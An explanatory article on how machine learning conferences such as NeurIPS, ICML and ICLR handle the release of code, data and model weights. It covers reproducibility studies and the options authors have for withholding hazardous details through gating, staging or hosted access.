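# Code, data and model release at machine learning conferences, and papers that withhold hazardous details

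## Why machine learning conferences began asking for code, data and models

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data. Its researchers publish mostly at conferences, while many other sciences rely on journals. Three of the largest conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each is held once a year, and an accepted paper counts as a full publication and carries weight in hiring and grant decisions. Admission is competitive. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions (24.52%) in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

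Since the late 2010s, machine learning conferences have asked authors for a paper's artifacts as well as its text. Artifacts are anything else the results depend on, such as code, data, prompts or trained models. Conferences ask for them so that other people can check the results and build on them, but some artifacts would also help someone do harm.

### How a conference judges a paper

The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 describes a fairly typical process. Authors upload an anonymous PDF with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, appendices and the paper checklist, which has questions on methods, release and ethics. They may add a separate file of code or data of up to 100MB. Several researchers in the field, who often have submissions of their own, review the paper. They score it and write comments, but they do not have to open the extra file.

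An area chair oversees the reviews and writes an initial summary of what could still change the outcome. The authors reply in writing and join a discussion, which then continues without them. The area chair recommends a decision, and the program chairs, who run the process, make the final one. If a paper is accepted, its authors submit the final text, called the camera-ready version, with their names and, if they choose, public links to their code. A reviewer or area chair who sees possible harm in a submission can also flag it for ethics review. The ethics reviewers only comment, but in extreme cases the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

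In explaining their policies for 2027, the ICLR chairs wrote that reviewers judge a paper's correctness and significance. They said correctness is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify. A reviewer who has only the PDF has to trust the authors about much of the experiment.

ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR all run their reviewing on the website OpenReview, but they open it to the public at different times. ICML keeps submissions closed during review, then publishes the original submission, supplementary material, reviews and authors' replies for accepted papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks to choose whether its reviews and discussion become public. ICLR is the most open. For its 2027 conference, the reviews went public on 29 October 2026, about six weeks before the decisions due on 9 December.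 After the decisions, every paper, including those rejected, becomes public under its authors' names.

Confidential submissions depend on the security of the website that hosts them. ICLR (2026) reported that, during reviewing for its 2026 conference, a malicious user exploited OpenReview's programming interface to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed. The leak did not involve code, but authors who upload sensitive code for reviewers rely on the same website.

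### Artifacts, weights and reproducibility

Suppose a team presents a model that imitates a person's voice from ten seconds of recorded speech. Its artifacts are the recordings, the code that trained the model, the code that runs it, and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without repeating the training, which is usually the expensive part.

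Release therefore comes in degrees. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, distinguish papers that release no code, papers that release weights and the code to run them, and papers that also release the training code. With only the weights and the code to run them, a reader could listen to the cloned voices and measure how good they are, but could hardly tell which recordings the team had trained on or how the training was done.

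"Reproducible" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, their account of the NeurIPS 2019 reforms, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) use a grid based on whether a second team uses the same data and whether it uses the same analysis.

| | Same analysis | Different analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | Reproducible | Robust |
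| Different data | Replicable | Generalisable |

If a second team runs the original voice-cloning code on the original recordings and gets the same scores, the result is reproducible. If the code does as well on new recordings, the result is replicable. If a team writes its own program from the paper's description and gets the same result on the original recordings, the result is robust. If the result holds with both new code and new recordings, it is generalisable. Reproducibility in this sense is the weakest of the four properties, but it depends most directly on release because checking it requires the original code and data.

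Researchers use "reproducible" and "replicable" in different ways. According to The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted definitions in 2013 that swapped the two terms. Some authors don't distinguish between them, so two published "reproducibility rates" may measure different things. According to the handbook, research on sensitive data can be reproducible even if some parts of it are not open.

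### From student projects to conference policy

By the late 2010s, good evidence showed that researchers struggled to repeat one another's work. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in *Nature* in which more than 70% of researchers had failed to reproduce another scientist's experiments. Machine learning papers left out data, code or settings, even though experiments run on computers should be easier to reproduce. Several studies also found that new methods often lost their advantage once researchers tuned the older ones as carefully.

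One finding suggested that incomplete reporting caused much of the trouble. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Pineau and colleagues warn that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help. Even so, the gap is wide enough that many papers probably omitted something a reader needed.

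The first organised response at these conferences was the 2018 ICLR reproducibility challenge, in which participants picked papers submitted to that year's conference and tried to reproduce their results. Most were graduate students doing it as a final course project. ICLR suited them because its submissions were public on OpenReview during review, so students could read a paper early and question its authors online. Participants took on 123 of the 981 submissions, and a second challenge in 2019 covered 90 of 1,591.

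ICML made code an optional part of submissions in 2019. In a list of answers to authors' concerns, program chairs Kamalika Chaudhuri and Ruslan Salakhutdinov said code would serve as extra evidence for a paper's results. Only the assigned reviewers and chairs would see it during review, and they had to delete their copies afterwards. Detailed pseudocode, which outlines a program in near-English, also counted as code. The chairs did not ask for private data, and authors could supply a toy dataset to show how the program worked. Papers with code would get more visibility. People already disagreed about whether conferences should make release compulsory, and one blog post from that year was titled *Code submission should be encouraged but not compulsory*.

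NeurIPS followed in the same year with a program in three parts:

- A code policy, which the program chairs drafted and the NeurIPS board approved before the May deadline. The conference expected code only for accepted papers, and only by the camera-ready deadline.
- A reproducibility checklist, which every author had to fill in at submission and again at camera-ready. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether the paper had clearly defined error bars. (For 36% of submissions the answer was that error bars did not apply, which Pineau and colleagues found surprising.)
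- A reproducibility challenge on the ICLR model, but for accepted papers and with the authors' names known. Participants from 73 institutions took on 173 papers, about an eighth of those accepted. Reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports, and the journal *ReScience C* published a small selection.

The checklist spread further than the challenge did. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first checklists at two other large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, to 2021 and at ICML to 2023, and reports that ICLR introduced an optional statement instead in 2022. A recent NeurIPS call continues the idea behind the challenge by inviting reproduction studies of machine learning papers published since 2025.

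### What the policies asked for, and how many authors complied

Pineau and colleagues set the code policies of three consecutive conferences beside the share of papers that came with code.

| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | With code at camera-ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors "may submit" it, along with proofs or data | no figure | under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | "We highly encourage authors to submit code"; its availability counts in the decision | 36% | 67% |
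| NeurIPS 2019 | "We expect (but not require)" it for accepted papers whose experiments present a new algorithm | 40% | 74.4% |

The wording gets stronger from row to row, but the pressure on authors does not rise quite as steadily. ICML only encouraged authors to submit code, but told them that its availability would count in the decision on their paper. The chairs' list of answers added that they expected good papers with credible results to get in without code. NeurIPS used the firmer word "expect", but set the date for after papers had been accepted. Neither conference made code a condition of publication.

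The submission figures cover all submitted papers, while the camera-ready figures cover only accepted ones, so the increase between them partly reflects a change in which papers were counted. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, report that 43% of the ICML papers later accepted already had code at submission. For those papers, the share rose from 43% to 67%, or to 64% using their camera-ready figure. The NeurIPS submission figure is also self-reported. At least one reviewer confirmed the code in 71.5% of the cases where authors said they had provided it, which lowers the share from roughly 39% to 28%.

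In the NeurIPS 2019 survey, reviewers reported that code was provided in 5,298 cases, but they looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, reviewers wished for code that was not provided.

The new policies probably did not cause the rise in code release. Coakley and colleagues used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. At NeurIPS, the share was already growing by about 5.0 percentage points a year before the 2019 checklist, and it grew by 4.9 points a year afterwards. Growth in the reporting of hardware at NeurIPS, however, rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. Plausibly, the checklist led authors to report details they had been leaving out, while code release was spreading anyway.

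More recently, code release has declined. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted accepted papers with public code at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found a marked fall at all five in 2025. At ICLR and at CVPR, one of the vision conferences, the decline began in 2023. The share of papers with public model weights also fell, but less sharply. The researchers did not measure the causes, but from experience they name lack of time to tidy the code, developers who have left, and companies that refuse for legal, security or competitive reasons.

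These series can't simply be joined together, because the results depend so much on the counting method. *Paper2Code* (2025), which presents a system that writes code from papers, reports that 19.5% of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 had official code. It looked for a link to GitHub, a code-hosting site, in each paper's abstract, but many authors put the link elsewhere.

### When release could do harm

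Pineau and colleagues list the objections that the NeurIPS organisers heard most often in 2019. People objected that some datasets were confidential, some software was proprietary, some experiments needed more computing power than any reviewer had, and shared code could spread mistakes. The list does not include the risk that released work could be misused.

Yet much of machine learning is dual use, that is, usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. The imaginary voice-cloning model could give a voice back to people who have lost theirs to illness, and it could let a fraudster telephone a pensioner in a grandchild's voice. The part of a work that would help someone cause such harm is its hazardous detail. Here that is chiefly the weights, though in other papers it may be a dataset or an exact recipe. The NeurIPS code of ethics now asks for information sufficient to reproduce the results,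 and in the same list asks authors to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. The voice-cloning team would have to satisfy both requests, and it has several ways to try:

- Omit the weights and publish the rest. Anyone who wants the model must then train it, which takes skill, recordings and money.
- Redact part of the data or prompts, for instance the recordings that taught the model to copy emotion.
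- Delay publication until banks that identify customers by voice have had time to switch to something else.
- Stage the release: put out a weaker version first, watch for misuse, and publish the stronger one later.
- Gate access, so that the weights go only to people who apply and are approved, or who accept conditions of use.

The first two are withholding in the ordinary sense, because they leave something out of the public release entirely. Delay and staging postpone general access to the model, and gating lets only some people check the work.

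At ICLR the team would have to decide before submitting whether to make its code public. Code that authors upload with a paper, or link to in its text, becomes public along with the paper. Authors who want to show code only to reviewers and area chairs must wait until the discussion opens, then post a link that only those people can see. Withdrawing the paper after the deadline does not keep the code private, because ICLR leaves withdrawn submissions public.

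## What the rules of 2026 require, and what they let authors withhold

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all encourage authors to publish code, but none requires it for every paper. Their rules differ more in how much a missing artifact can count against a paper, and in whether a risk of misuse is an acceptable reason to withhold it. NeurIPS has the most detailed rules, and several other venues have adapted parts of them.

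### The NeurIPS checklist

The NeurIPS paper checklist for 2026 has 16 questions. Authors answer each one with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a justification of a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers can all read the answers. The final version appears with the published paper, so if a paper is accepted, its authors must publicly give their reason for anything they withhold. Reviewers should treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. A "no" with a proper justification is "perfectly acceptable" and is generally not grounds for rejection.

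Under item 5, authors state whether they provide open access to their data and code, and NeurIPS explicitly accepts "no" as an answer. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new open-source benchmark. That exception makes sense because other researchers need access to a benchmark to test their own models on it. It is less clear whether the exception extends to weights, which are arguably central to any paper whose contribution is a trained model, because item 5 mentions only data and code.

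Item 4, which covers models, is stricter. NeurIPS asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce the main results, whether or not the authors provide code, and warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably if the paper contains experiments. Every submission must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which for a new model means a way to either use it or rebuild it. The authors could publish the weights, write detailed instructions, or host the model on their own server so that others can run inputs through it without having the weights. They may restrict access to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results.

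Authors may withhold both code and weights if they provide something else in their place. This is difficult when a full description would be as dangerous as the code. A hosted model solves the problem for some papers, but it does little when the hazardous detail is a recipe, such as a set of prompts that defeats the safety filters of other companies' models. NeurIPS invites authors to describe their own way of making the work reproducible in awkward cases, and it neither mentions hazard as one of these cases nor excludes it.

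Under item 11, authors state what safeguards they have put in place for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. NeurIPS concedes that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks for a good-faith effort. The question is written for authors who are releasing something. "N/A" means that the paper poses no such risk, so it does not suit a team that withheld its model because of the risk. The sensible answer for that team is "yes", with the withholding described as the safeguard. Item 10, on broader impacts, lists gated release, monitoring for misuse, and publishing defences together with attacks as possible mitigations. Neither item mentions withholding a model altogether.

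The code guidelines that item 5 refers to are stricter. NeurIPS calls it best practice for responsible research to include code with an accepted paper that rests on experiments. Authors whose code does not run by itself must explain why, and the guidelines suggest two possible reasons, specialised hardware and software libraries that are not free. The list is open-ended, so authors can also cite the risk of misuse, but no official wording covers that reason.

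### Two clauses in the code of ethics

In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS words its requests for safeguards and for reproducibility roughly as follows.

| | Responsible release | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Which work | Models with a high risk of misuse or dual use | Any work submitted to the conference |
| What authors should do | Release the model with the safeguards needed for controlled use | Supply enough information to reproduce the results |
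| Examples | Users must accept a code of conduct before they get access | Descriptions of the code, the code itself, data, weights, or a description of the computing power needed |

Most papers can satisfy both clauses. The reproducibility clause calls for sufficient information and lists examples of what this "can include", so authors need not supply all of them. The handbook is also slightly more permissive than the stand-alone code of ethics on the NeurIPS website, which lists "the code" as an example but doesn't mention descriptions of it. Under the handbook's wording, a team could restrict access to its model, describe its code in prose and still comply with both clauses.

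The two clauses conflict when any description that lets readers reproduce the result would also let them misuse it. NeurIPS does not rank one above the other. Both are worded as what authors "should" do, and both are in a list that NeurIPS introduces as proposals for reducing harm. In the same list, NeurIPS stresses access to code, weights and settings so that outsiders can scrutinise the work, but only for artifacts that authors are releasing anyway.

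The code of ethics is clearer about security flaws. Authors who expose a vulnerability in someone's system should follow the owner's procedures for responsible disclosure, which usually means telling the owner privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing the details. This is the closest the code comes to requiring authors to withhold something, and it normally only delays publication of the details.

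### Where withholding can cost points

NeurIPS reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. The descriptions of the overall scores mention both reproducibility and ethics.

| Overall score | Reproducibility | Ethical considerations |
|---|---|---|
| 6, strong accept | Exceptionally strong | None unaddressed |
| 5, accept | Good to excellent | None unaddressed |
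| 4, borderline accept | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 3, borderline reject | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2, reject | Inadequate | Incompletely addressed |
| 1, strong reject | Not mentioned | Unaddressed |

The same handbook reminds reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. This can be consistent with the score descriptions, because a paper without code may still be reproducible from its text. But each reviewer decides what counts as adequate, and NeurIPS does not tell reviewers to be more lenient when authors withhold something for safety. The descriptions of scores 6 and 5 also call for strong "resources" without defining the word, which a reviewer could easily take to mean released code, data and models.

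Withholding can also lower two of the narrower ratings, clarity and significance. In its guidance on clarity, NeurIPS describes a superbly written paper as one from which an expert could reproduce the results. On significance, reviewers consider whether others are likely to use or build on the ideas, and whether the paper provides unique data. A dataset that nobody outside the team can open will probably score worse on significance than a public one. The risk is smaller for theory papers, because reviewers should not penalise them for a lack of experiments.

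NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors, not punish them, for being open about limitations and possible harm to society. A team should therefore not lose points for describing how criminals might use its model, though it could still lose points for withholding the weights.

### Who can flag a paper and who can reject it

Reviewers and area chairs can flag a NeurIPS paper, but only the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds alone. Authors can respond to the ethics reviewers' comments. The review form lists eight kinds of major concern, including "safety and security" and "deception and harassment". None of the eight covers sharing too little, so a reviewer who thinks a refusal to release is unjustified will normally give the paper lower scores.

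Reviewers who flag a paper should not also lower its score in advance. A flag means that the concern would justify rejection if the ethics reviewers confirmed it. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to take up to five papers. It scheduled the main period for 6 to 20 July, just before authors received their reviews, and an emergency period followed from 22 July to 13 August. Since the discussion with authors closed on 3 August, a late flag could leave a team little time to answer.

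Reviewers should take some concerns straight to the area chair because they are already clear and need no ethics review. NeurIPS gives as examples a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. In the second case, the area chair may ask for a revision in the camera-ready version or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it to another conference. The area chair can therefore reject a paper for not discussing misuse, even if the program chairs don't invoke their power to reject on ethical grounds.

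### An image model goes through the NeurIPS process

A hypothetical team adapts a public image model to produce realistic photographs of a particular person from three snapshots. Film studios would want to use it, but so would people who want to fake nude pictures of a classmate. The team publishes its evaluation code and describes the method in general terms. It withholds the weights, and also the final-stage training script, because anyone could use that script to rebuild the model in a day. Registered researchers can use a hosted copy that filters requests and watermarks every picture.

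The team could fill in the relevant parts of the NeurIPS checklist like this.

| Item | Answer | Justification the team could give |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes | Researchers can repeat the main tests on the hosted copy with the published evaluation code. |
| 5. Open data and code | No | The evaluation code is open. The script for the last training stage would make the model cheap to rebuild and misuse. |
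| 9. Code of ethics | Yes | Controlled access follows the clause on models with a high risk of misuse. |
| 10. Broader impacts | Yes | The paper discusses uses in film as well as fraud and fake intimate pictures. |
| 11. Safeguards | Yes | The weights are not public, and the hosted copy has registration, filters and watermarks. |
| 13. New assets | Yes | Documentation comes with the evaluation code and the hosted copy. |

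The answer to item 4 is the easiest to attack. Outsiders can use the hosted copy to check that the pictures look as good as the paper reports, but they will find it much harder to check that the new training stage made them good, because they cannot run the training with and without it. "Yes" is defensible if the paper's main claim is about the model's quality, but a reviewer could fairly call it generous if the claim is about the training method.

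Item 5 is safer because NeurIPS accepts the "no", though the team should state which experiments a reader cannot rerun. The team could not plausibly answer "N/A" on item 10, because the guidelines use almost this case as their example. They say it is legitimate to point out that better generative models could be used to produce deepfakes, but that a paper on a generic training algorithm need not do so. The remaining items raise the same questions as for any other image paper, such as whether the public model's licence allows the adaptation and how much computing power the experiments took.

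NeurIPS makes authors responsible for letting reviewers follow links anonymously. A registration form would require reviewers to identify themselves, so the team has to give them access to the hosted copy without signing up.

On the review form, withholding the weights should not lower the originality score, because the idea is equally new either way. Quality depends on whether the evidence supports the claims, and the hosted copy helps the team here because a reviewer can try new snapshots and check whether the pictures in the paper were unusually good. Clarity could drop from 4 to 3 because an expert could not rebuild the model from the text. Significance could also drop if the reviewer expects few people to build on a model they cannot alter. Under "limitations", the reviewer should credit the team for describing the dangers. In the space for questions, the reviewer might offer a higher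 score if the team adds a smaller experiment that outsiders can repeat.

An overall score of 6 looks out of reach because it would need exceptionally strong reproducibility. The NeurIPS instructions allow a reviewer to give a 5 if they consider the hosted copy a good substitute, or a 3 or 2 if they consider it inadequate. A reviewer who suspects that the hosted copy's filters are weak can also flag the paper under "deception and harassment" and leave the score unchanged until the ethics reviewers have commented.

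### How other venues compare

ICML goes further than NeurIPS in counting code towards acceptance. ICML states in its 2026 instructions that it will consider "reproducibility of results and easy availability of code" when deciding on papers, much as it did in 2019. The word "easy" matters to a cautious team, because code that people must apply for is not easily available. ICML also requires authors, in its call for papers, to support their claims with reproducible experiments, sound theory or both.

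ICML's scale for overall scores closely resembles that of NeurIPS, except in the description of a 2. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper with technical flaws, weak evaluation, inadequate reproducibility *and* incompletely addressed ethical considerations, while ICML joins a similar list with *or*. Read literally, the ICML wording makes inadequate reproducibility alone enough for a "reject", though few reviewers probably read the form that closely.

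In its *Research Ethics* policy, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify dangers directly tied to their work and to explain their decisions. It strongly encourages them to propose mitigations, but they need not cover speculative misuse of general-purpose methods. The policy has no clause on withholding, though it refers readers to the NeurIPS code of ethics for a fuller discussion. Every paper must also carry an impact statement. Authors with nothing particular to report may paste in a stock sentence saying so, but ICML warns that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper. The image team could not credibly use the stock sentence and also explain that its weights were too dangerous to publish. It also could not safely upload the training script as supplementary material, because ICML makes that material public if it accepts the paper.

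ICLR's 2027 guidelines encourage authors to provide code and recommend two optional statements. The reproducibility statement is a paragraph that directs readers to the parts of the paper, appendix or code that would help them repeat the work. The ethics statement can be up to a page long, and its suggested topics include "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", which makes it an obvious place for a team to explain why it withheld something. The guidelines state no penalty for leaving out code and list no acceptable reasons for doing so.

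ACL Rolling Review is the shared reviewing service for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which cover research on human language. Its checklist derives largely from the NeurIPS checklist of 2021. ACL Rolling Review asks authors whether they documented their artifacts and stated the licences, but not whether they released any code. A "no" is not grounds for rejection, but reviewers consider the checklist, and the service rejects papers whose authors systematically omit justifications. Under potential risks, the service asks authors to consider dual use and suggests gated release as a mitigation. Its call for papers also lets authors name "publicly available software and/or pre-trained models" as a type of contribution, a claim that a team gives up if it withholds its model.

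The ACL rules on ethics review are harder to reconcile. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* give dual use as an example of an ethical issue. But the ACL ethics committee advises organisers that ethics chairs should judge how the authors did the research, and consider future uses only as far as the authors discuss them. This could discourage authors from mentioning a possible misuse, since describing it allows the chairs to consider it. Under the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, a missing ethical considerations section does not justify a full ethics review, because the section is optional. NeurIPS treats a failure to discuss dual use much more severely.

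AAAI's checklist is firmer about data. The 2023 edition of the *Reproducibility Checklist* asks whether authors will make all new datasets public on publication, under a licence that allows free use for research. They can answer "yes", "partial", "no" or "NA". A completed *Reproducibility Checklist* (2025) has the same wording. A team that removes the most dangerous entries from a dataset before publishing it could answer "partial", an option NeurIPS does not offer. The companion guide, *How-to for AAAI Reproducibility Guidelines*, recommends sharing artifacts but does not require it. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave authors three days after the paper deadline to submit their code.

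IJCAI accepts that some authors have good reasons for not sharing code or data. The reasons it discusses for 2026 are privacy, data that are hard to anonymise, and ownership of code or data. It still expects results to be "reproducible in principle", so authors who keep their code private must describe the algorithm well enough for someone else to reimplement it. Reviewers may also distinguish between papers by how much effort that would take. This suits a company protecting its software better than a team protecting the public, because a description detailed enough to rebuild a dangerous tool would also help people who want to misuse it.

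The ethics guidelines of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) focus on what authors write about harm. TMLR expects authors to discuss possible misuse and ways to reduce it, and evaluates submissions partly on the depth of that discussion. In rare cases it may reject a paper that violates key ethical principles. The guidelines contain no rule on releasing or withholding artifacts, but two of TMLR's suggestions reduce the need to withhold. TMLR suggests that a paper that presents a new attack should also supply defences. It also suggests that authors replace a harmful application with a harmless one if the application is incidental to the idea, for example by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. The image team might follow the second suggestion by publishing a complete version that works only on pets.

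The NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track has the clearest exception for risky material, though its rules on release are otherwise the strictest. If a paper's main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a benchmarking platform or a data generator, NeurIPS requires working code at submission. For evaluation tools, reviewers should reject a paper without code unless the authors give a convincing justification. Authors may leave code out of analytical papers but must explain why in a separate field, and reviewers then decide whether they can assess the claims without it.

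New datasets must be open to reviewers from the day of submission, and reviewers should not have to write to the lead researcher for access. In rare cases, NeurIPS allows gated access "for ethical or public-interest reasons", provided that an established and efficient process checks who is applying. Reviewers still get access to the gated data. Too much openness can also count against a paper. As an example of when to request an ethics review, the track describes a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that seems to lack appropriate gating, where the reviewer does not know the field well enough to advise the authors.

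| Venue | What it requests | Does release count in the decision? | Is hazard a recognised reason to withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Code encouraged; some route to reproducing the results required | Yes, through the scores; missing code alone cannot sink a paper unless it is central | Partly: controlled access for risky models, nothing specific on code |
| NeurIPS 2026, Evaluations and Datasets | Code for reusable tools; datasets open to reviewers at submission | Yes; missing code can mean rejection | Yes for datasets, through gated access in rare cases |
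| ICML 2026 | Code encouraged; impact statement required | Yes, including how easy the code is to get | No clause; authors should discuss risks and mitigations |
| ICLR 2027 | Code encouraged; reproducibility and ethics statements recommended | No stated weight | Not named; harmful insights are a topic for the ethics statement |
| ACL Rolling Review | Checklist on artifacts, experiments and risks | No question on code release; the checklist is one factor | Partly: gated release is a suggested mitigation |
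| AAAI | Checklist, including public release of new datasets | Sharing is not mandatory | Not in the dataset question, though authors can answer "partial" or "no" |
| IJCAI 2026 | Code and data encouraged; results reproducible in principle | Yes, through the effort needed to reproduce the work | The reasons discussed are privacy and ownership |
| TMLR | Discussion of harms and mitigations | The depth of that discussion counts | No rule on release in the ethics guidelines |

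## The case for demanding code, and the case for only encouraging it

Some researchers wanted authors to share all their code long before ICML and NeurIPS had code policies. In 2007, sixteen of them wrote in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that reproducibility would be easy to achieve "simply by sharing the full code used for experiments". At a NeurIPS workshop in 2008, most participants seemed to agree that authors should submit every artifact behind their results. Drummond, who thought the idea was a mistake, reports both in *Replicability is not Reproducibility* (2009). The first argument for demanding code is that a paper has room for only a little of an experiment.

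### What the text leaves out

A machine learning experiment depends on many small choices, such as how fast the model learns and when training stops. At NeurIPS in December 2018, Pineau presented a survey of 50 papers from that year on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Of these papers, 90% listed all the settings for their own method, but only 60% listed them for the older methods they compared it with, and 20% explained how the settings were chosen. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the new method is better or was just tuned more carefully.

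In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to rebuild 255 papers from the text alone. Each paper presented a new algorithm and appeared between 1984 and 2017. He excluded a paper if he had seen the authors' code before he succeeded. A paper passed if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He accepted approximate matches, so if a paper reported a method 700 times faster than its rivals, 300 times faster was close enough. In the grid that Pineau and colleagues use, this is closer to a test of robustness than of reproducibility, because he wrote his own code.

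| Contact with the authors | Papers | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors replied to questions | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| No contact | 205 | 139 | 68% |
| All papers | 255 | 162 | 63.5% |

The 85% and 4% figures cover only a fifth of the sample. Those papers were probably harder to reproduce than the rest, since Raff often wrote to authors because something in the paper was missing or unclear. That would explain why he did much better with papers whose authors he never contacted than with those whose authors ignored him. The gap between the two groups he contacted doesn't measure only the value of the authors' help, because confident authors may have been more likely to reply and, as Raff notes, a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Still, he reproduced 22 papers after hearing from their authors, which suggests that they often knew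 something they had not written down.

Raff kept no record of why attempts failed, but he rarely suspected that a result was false. From memory, he lists unclear notation, omitted steps, formulas whose derivatives he had to work out himself, and missing settings that turned out to matter. Working code would resolve most of these problems, because a program cannot run with a step missing.

But papers whose authors had released code were not significantly easier to reproduce from the text. This suggests that authors who release code write no clearer papers than those who don't. It doesn't show whether the code itself helps, because Raff deliberately didn't look at it. The best predictor of success was readability, which he scored by how many readings he needed to implement the paper fully. He reproduced every paper that took only one reading. The measure is close to circular, though, because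 a paper he had to read six times was by definition hard for him to implement.

Raff did all this work alone, and he often picked well-known algorithms for a software library he was writing. Many of them already had lecture notes and other explanations, which may have raised his success rate. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer called the biased sample its main weakness and another found the definition of success vague. Raff also never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, so his 63.5% success rate is weak evidence about today's largest models.

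The best evidence on how much code helps readers who use it comes from Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest without contacting the authors. They reproduced at least part of six of the seven papers that came with code and data, but only five of the 15 that came with data alone. It did not seem to matter whether the code was untidy or incomplete. Much of the benefit was probably saved time, since the team recorded 12 of the 15 attempts without code as using the full 40 hours, compared with two of the seven with code.

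With so few papers, the standard 95% intervals are wide, running from about 49% to 97% for papers with code and from 15% to 58% for those without. Lacking better data, Coakley and colleagues applied the two success rates to the number of papers with and without code in each year. They estimated that the share of reproducible AI papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but they call the result highly uncertain.

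### Hidden errors and borrowed credit

Some mistakes can't be detected by reading a paper, however well it is written. Hicsonmez and colleagues give the examples of models trained on their own test data and benchmark scores that depend partly on processing tricks the authors barely mention or leave out. They worry most about what they call "toxic" papers, which report record results that nobody can reproduce. Reviewers expect a new method to beat the best published score. If that score depends on an undisclosed trick, an honestly reported method may fall short and never get published.

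The blog post *ICML 2019 encouraged code submission. That is great!*, by an area chair at that conference, treats code as part of the authors' burden of proof. When a paper's main claim is that a method works well in practice, reviewers must be convinced that the experiments happened as described, and the area chair saw no better evidence than the implementation. Reviewers of antenna designs never see the antenna, and nobody objects, but the area chair answered that computer science conferences are far more competitive, so authors gain more from acceptance and should give more back. The area chair thought results without methods belonged at a trade show, since a founder could use ICML papers to impress investors while leaving out the five extra tricks that make the product work.

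Yet the same post supports encouraging authors to release code, but not requiring it. Authors would then show by their choice whether they accept the "social contract", and reviewers could take that into account. But reviewers can't tell from a missing repository whether the authors are guarding a product, protecting patients' records or worried about misuse.

Hicsonmez and colleagues are more critical of companies that withhold code. They argue that withholding it gains a company only a little time if the paper has enough detail for a competitor to rebuild the method, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value. The second claim is a bit too strong, because a paper can show that something is possible without explaining every step.

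Release also lets other people build on the work. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. They stress that this is a correlation, and better-resourced teams may be more likely both to release code and to be cited often. Reuse is also concentrated, with the most acknowledged fifth of code repositories receiving 81.5% of all acknowledgements. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) object that many papers on attacks against language models are not reproducible, partly because the papers withhold the prompts.

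These arguments don't all support the same remedy. A reviewer who inspects the code in confidence could catch a hidden error, and a better-written paper could supply a missing setting. But people can build freely on an artifact only if they have access to it.

### Langford's case for keeping it optional

John Langford, a machine learning researcher, argued against requiring code in a 2019 blog post. He accepted that poor reproducibility was a serious problem, and recalled that unreliable results had once helped to make neural networks unpopular. But he considered reproducibility one value among several. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its code was not public and few people could repeat the training, so an absolute rule would have excluded the paper, even though it showed what was possible and described an algorithm that others could study.

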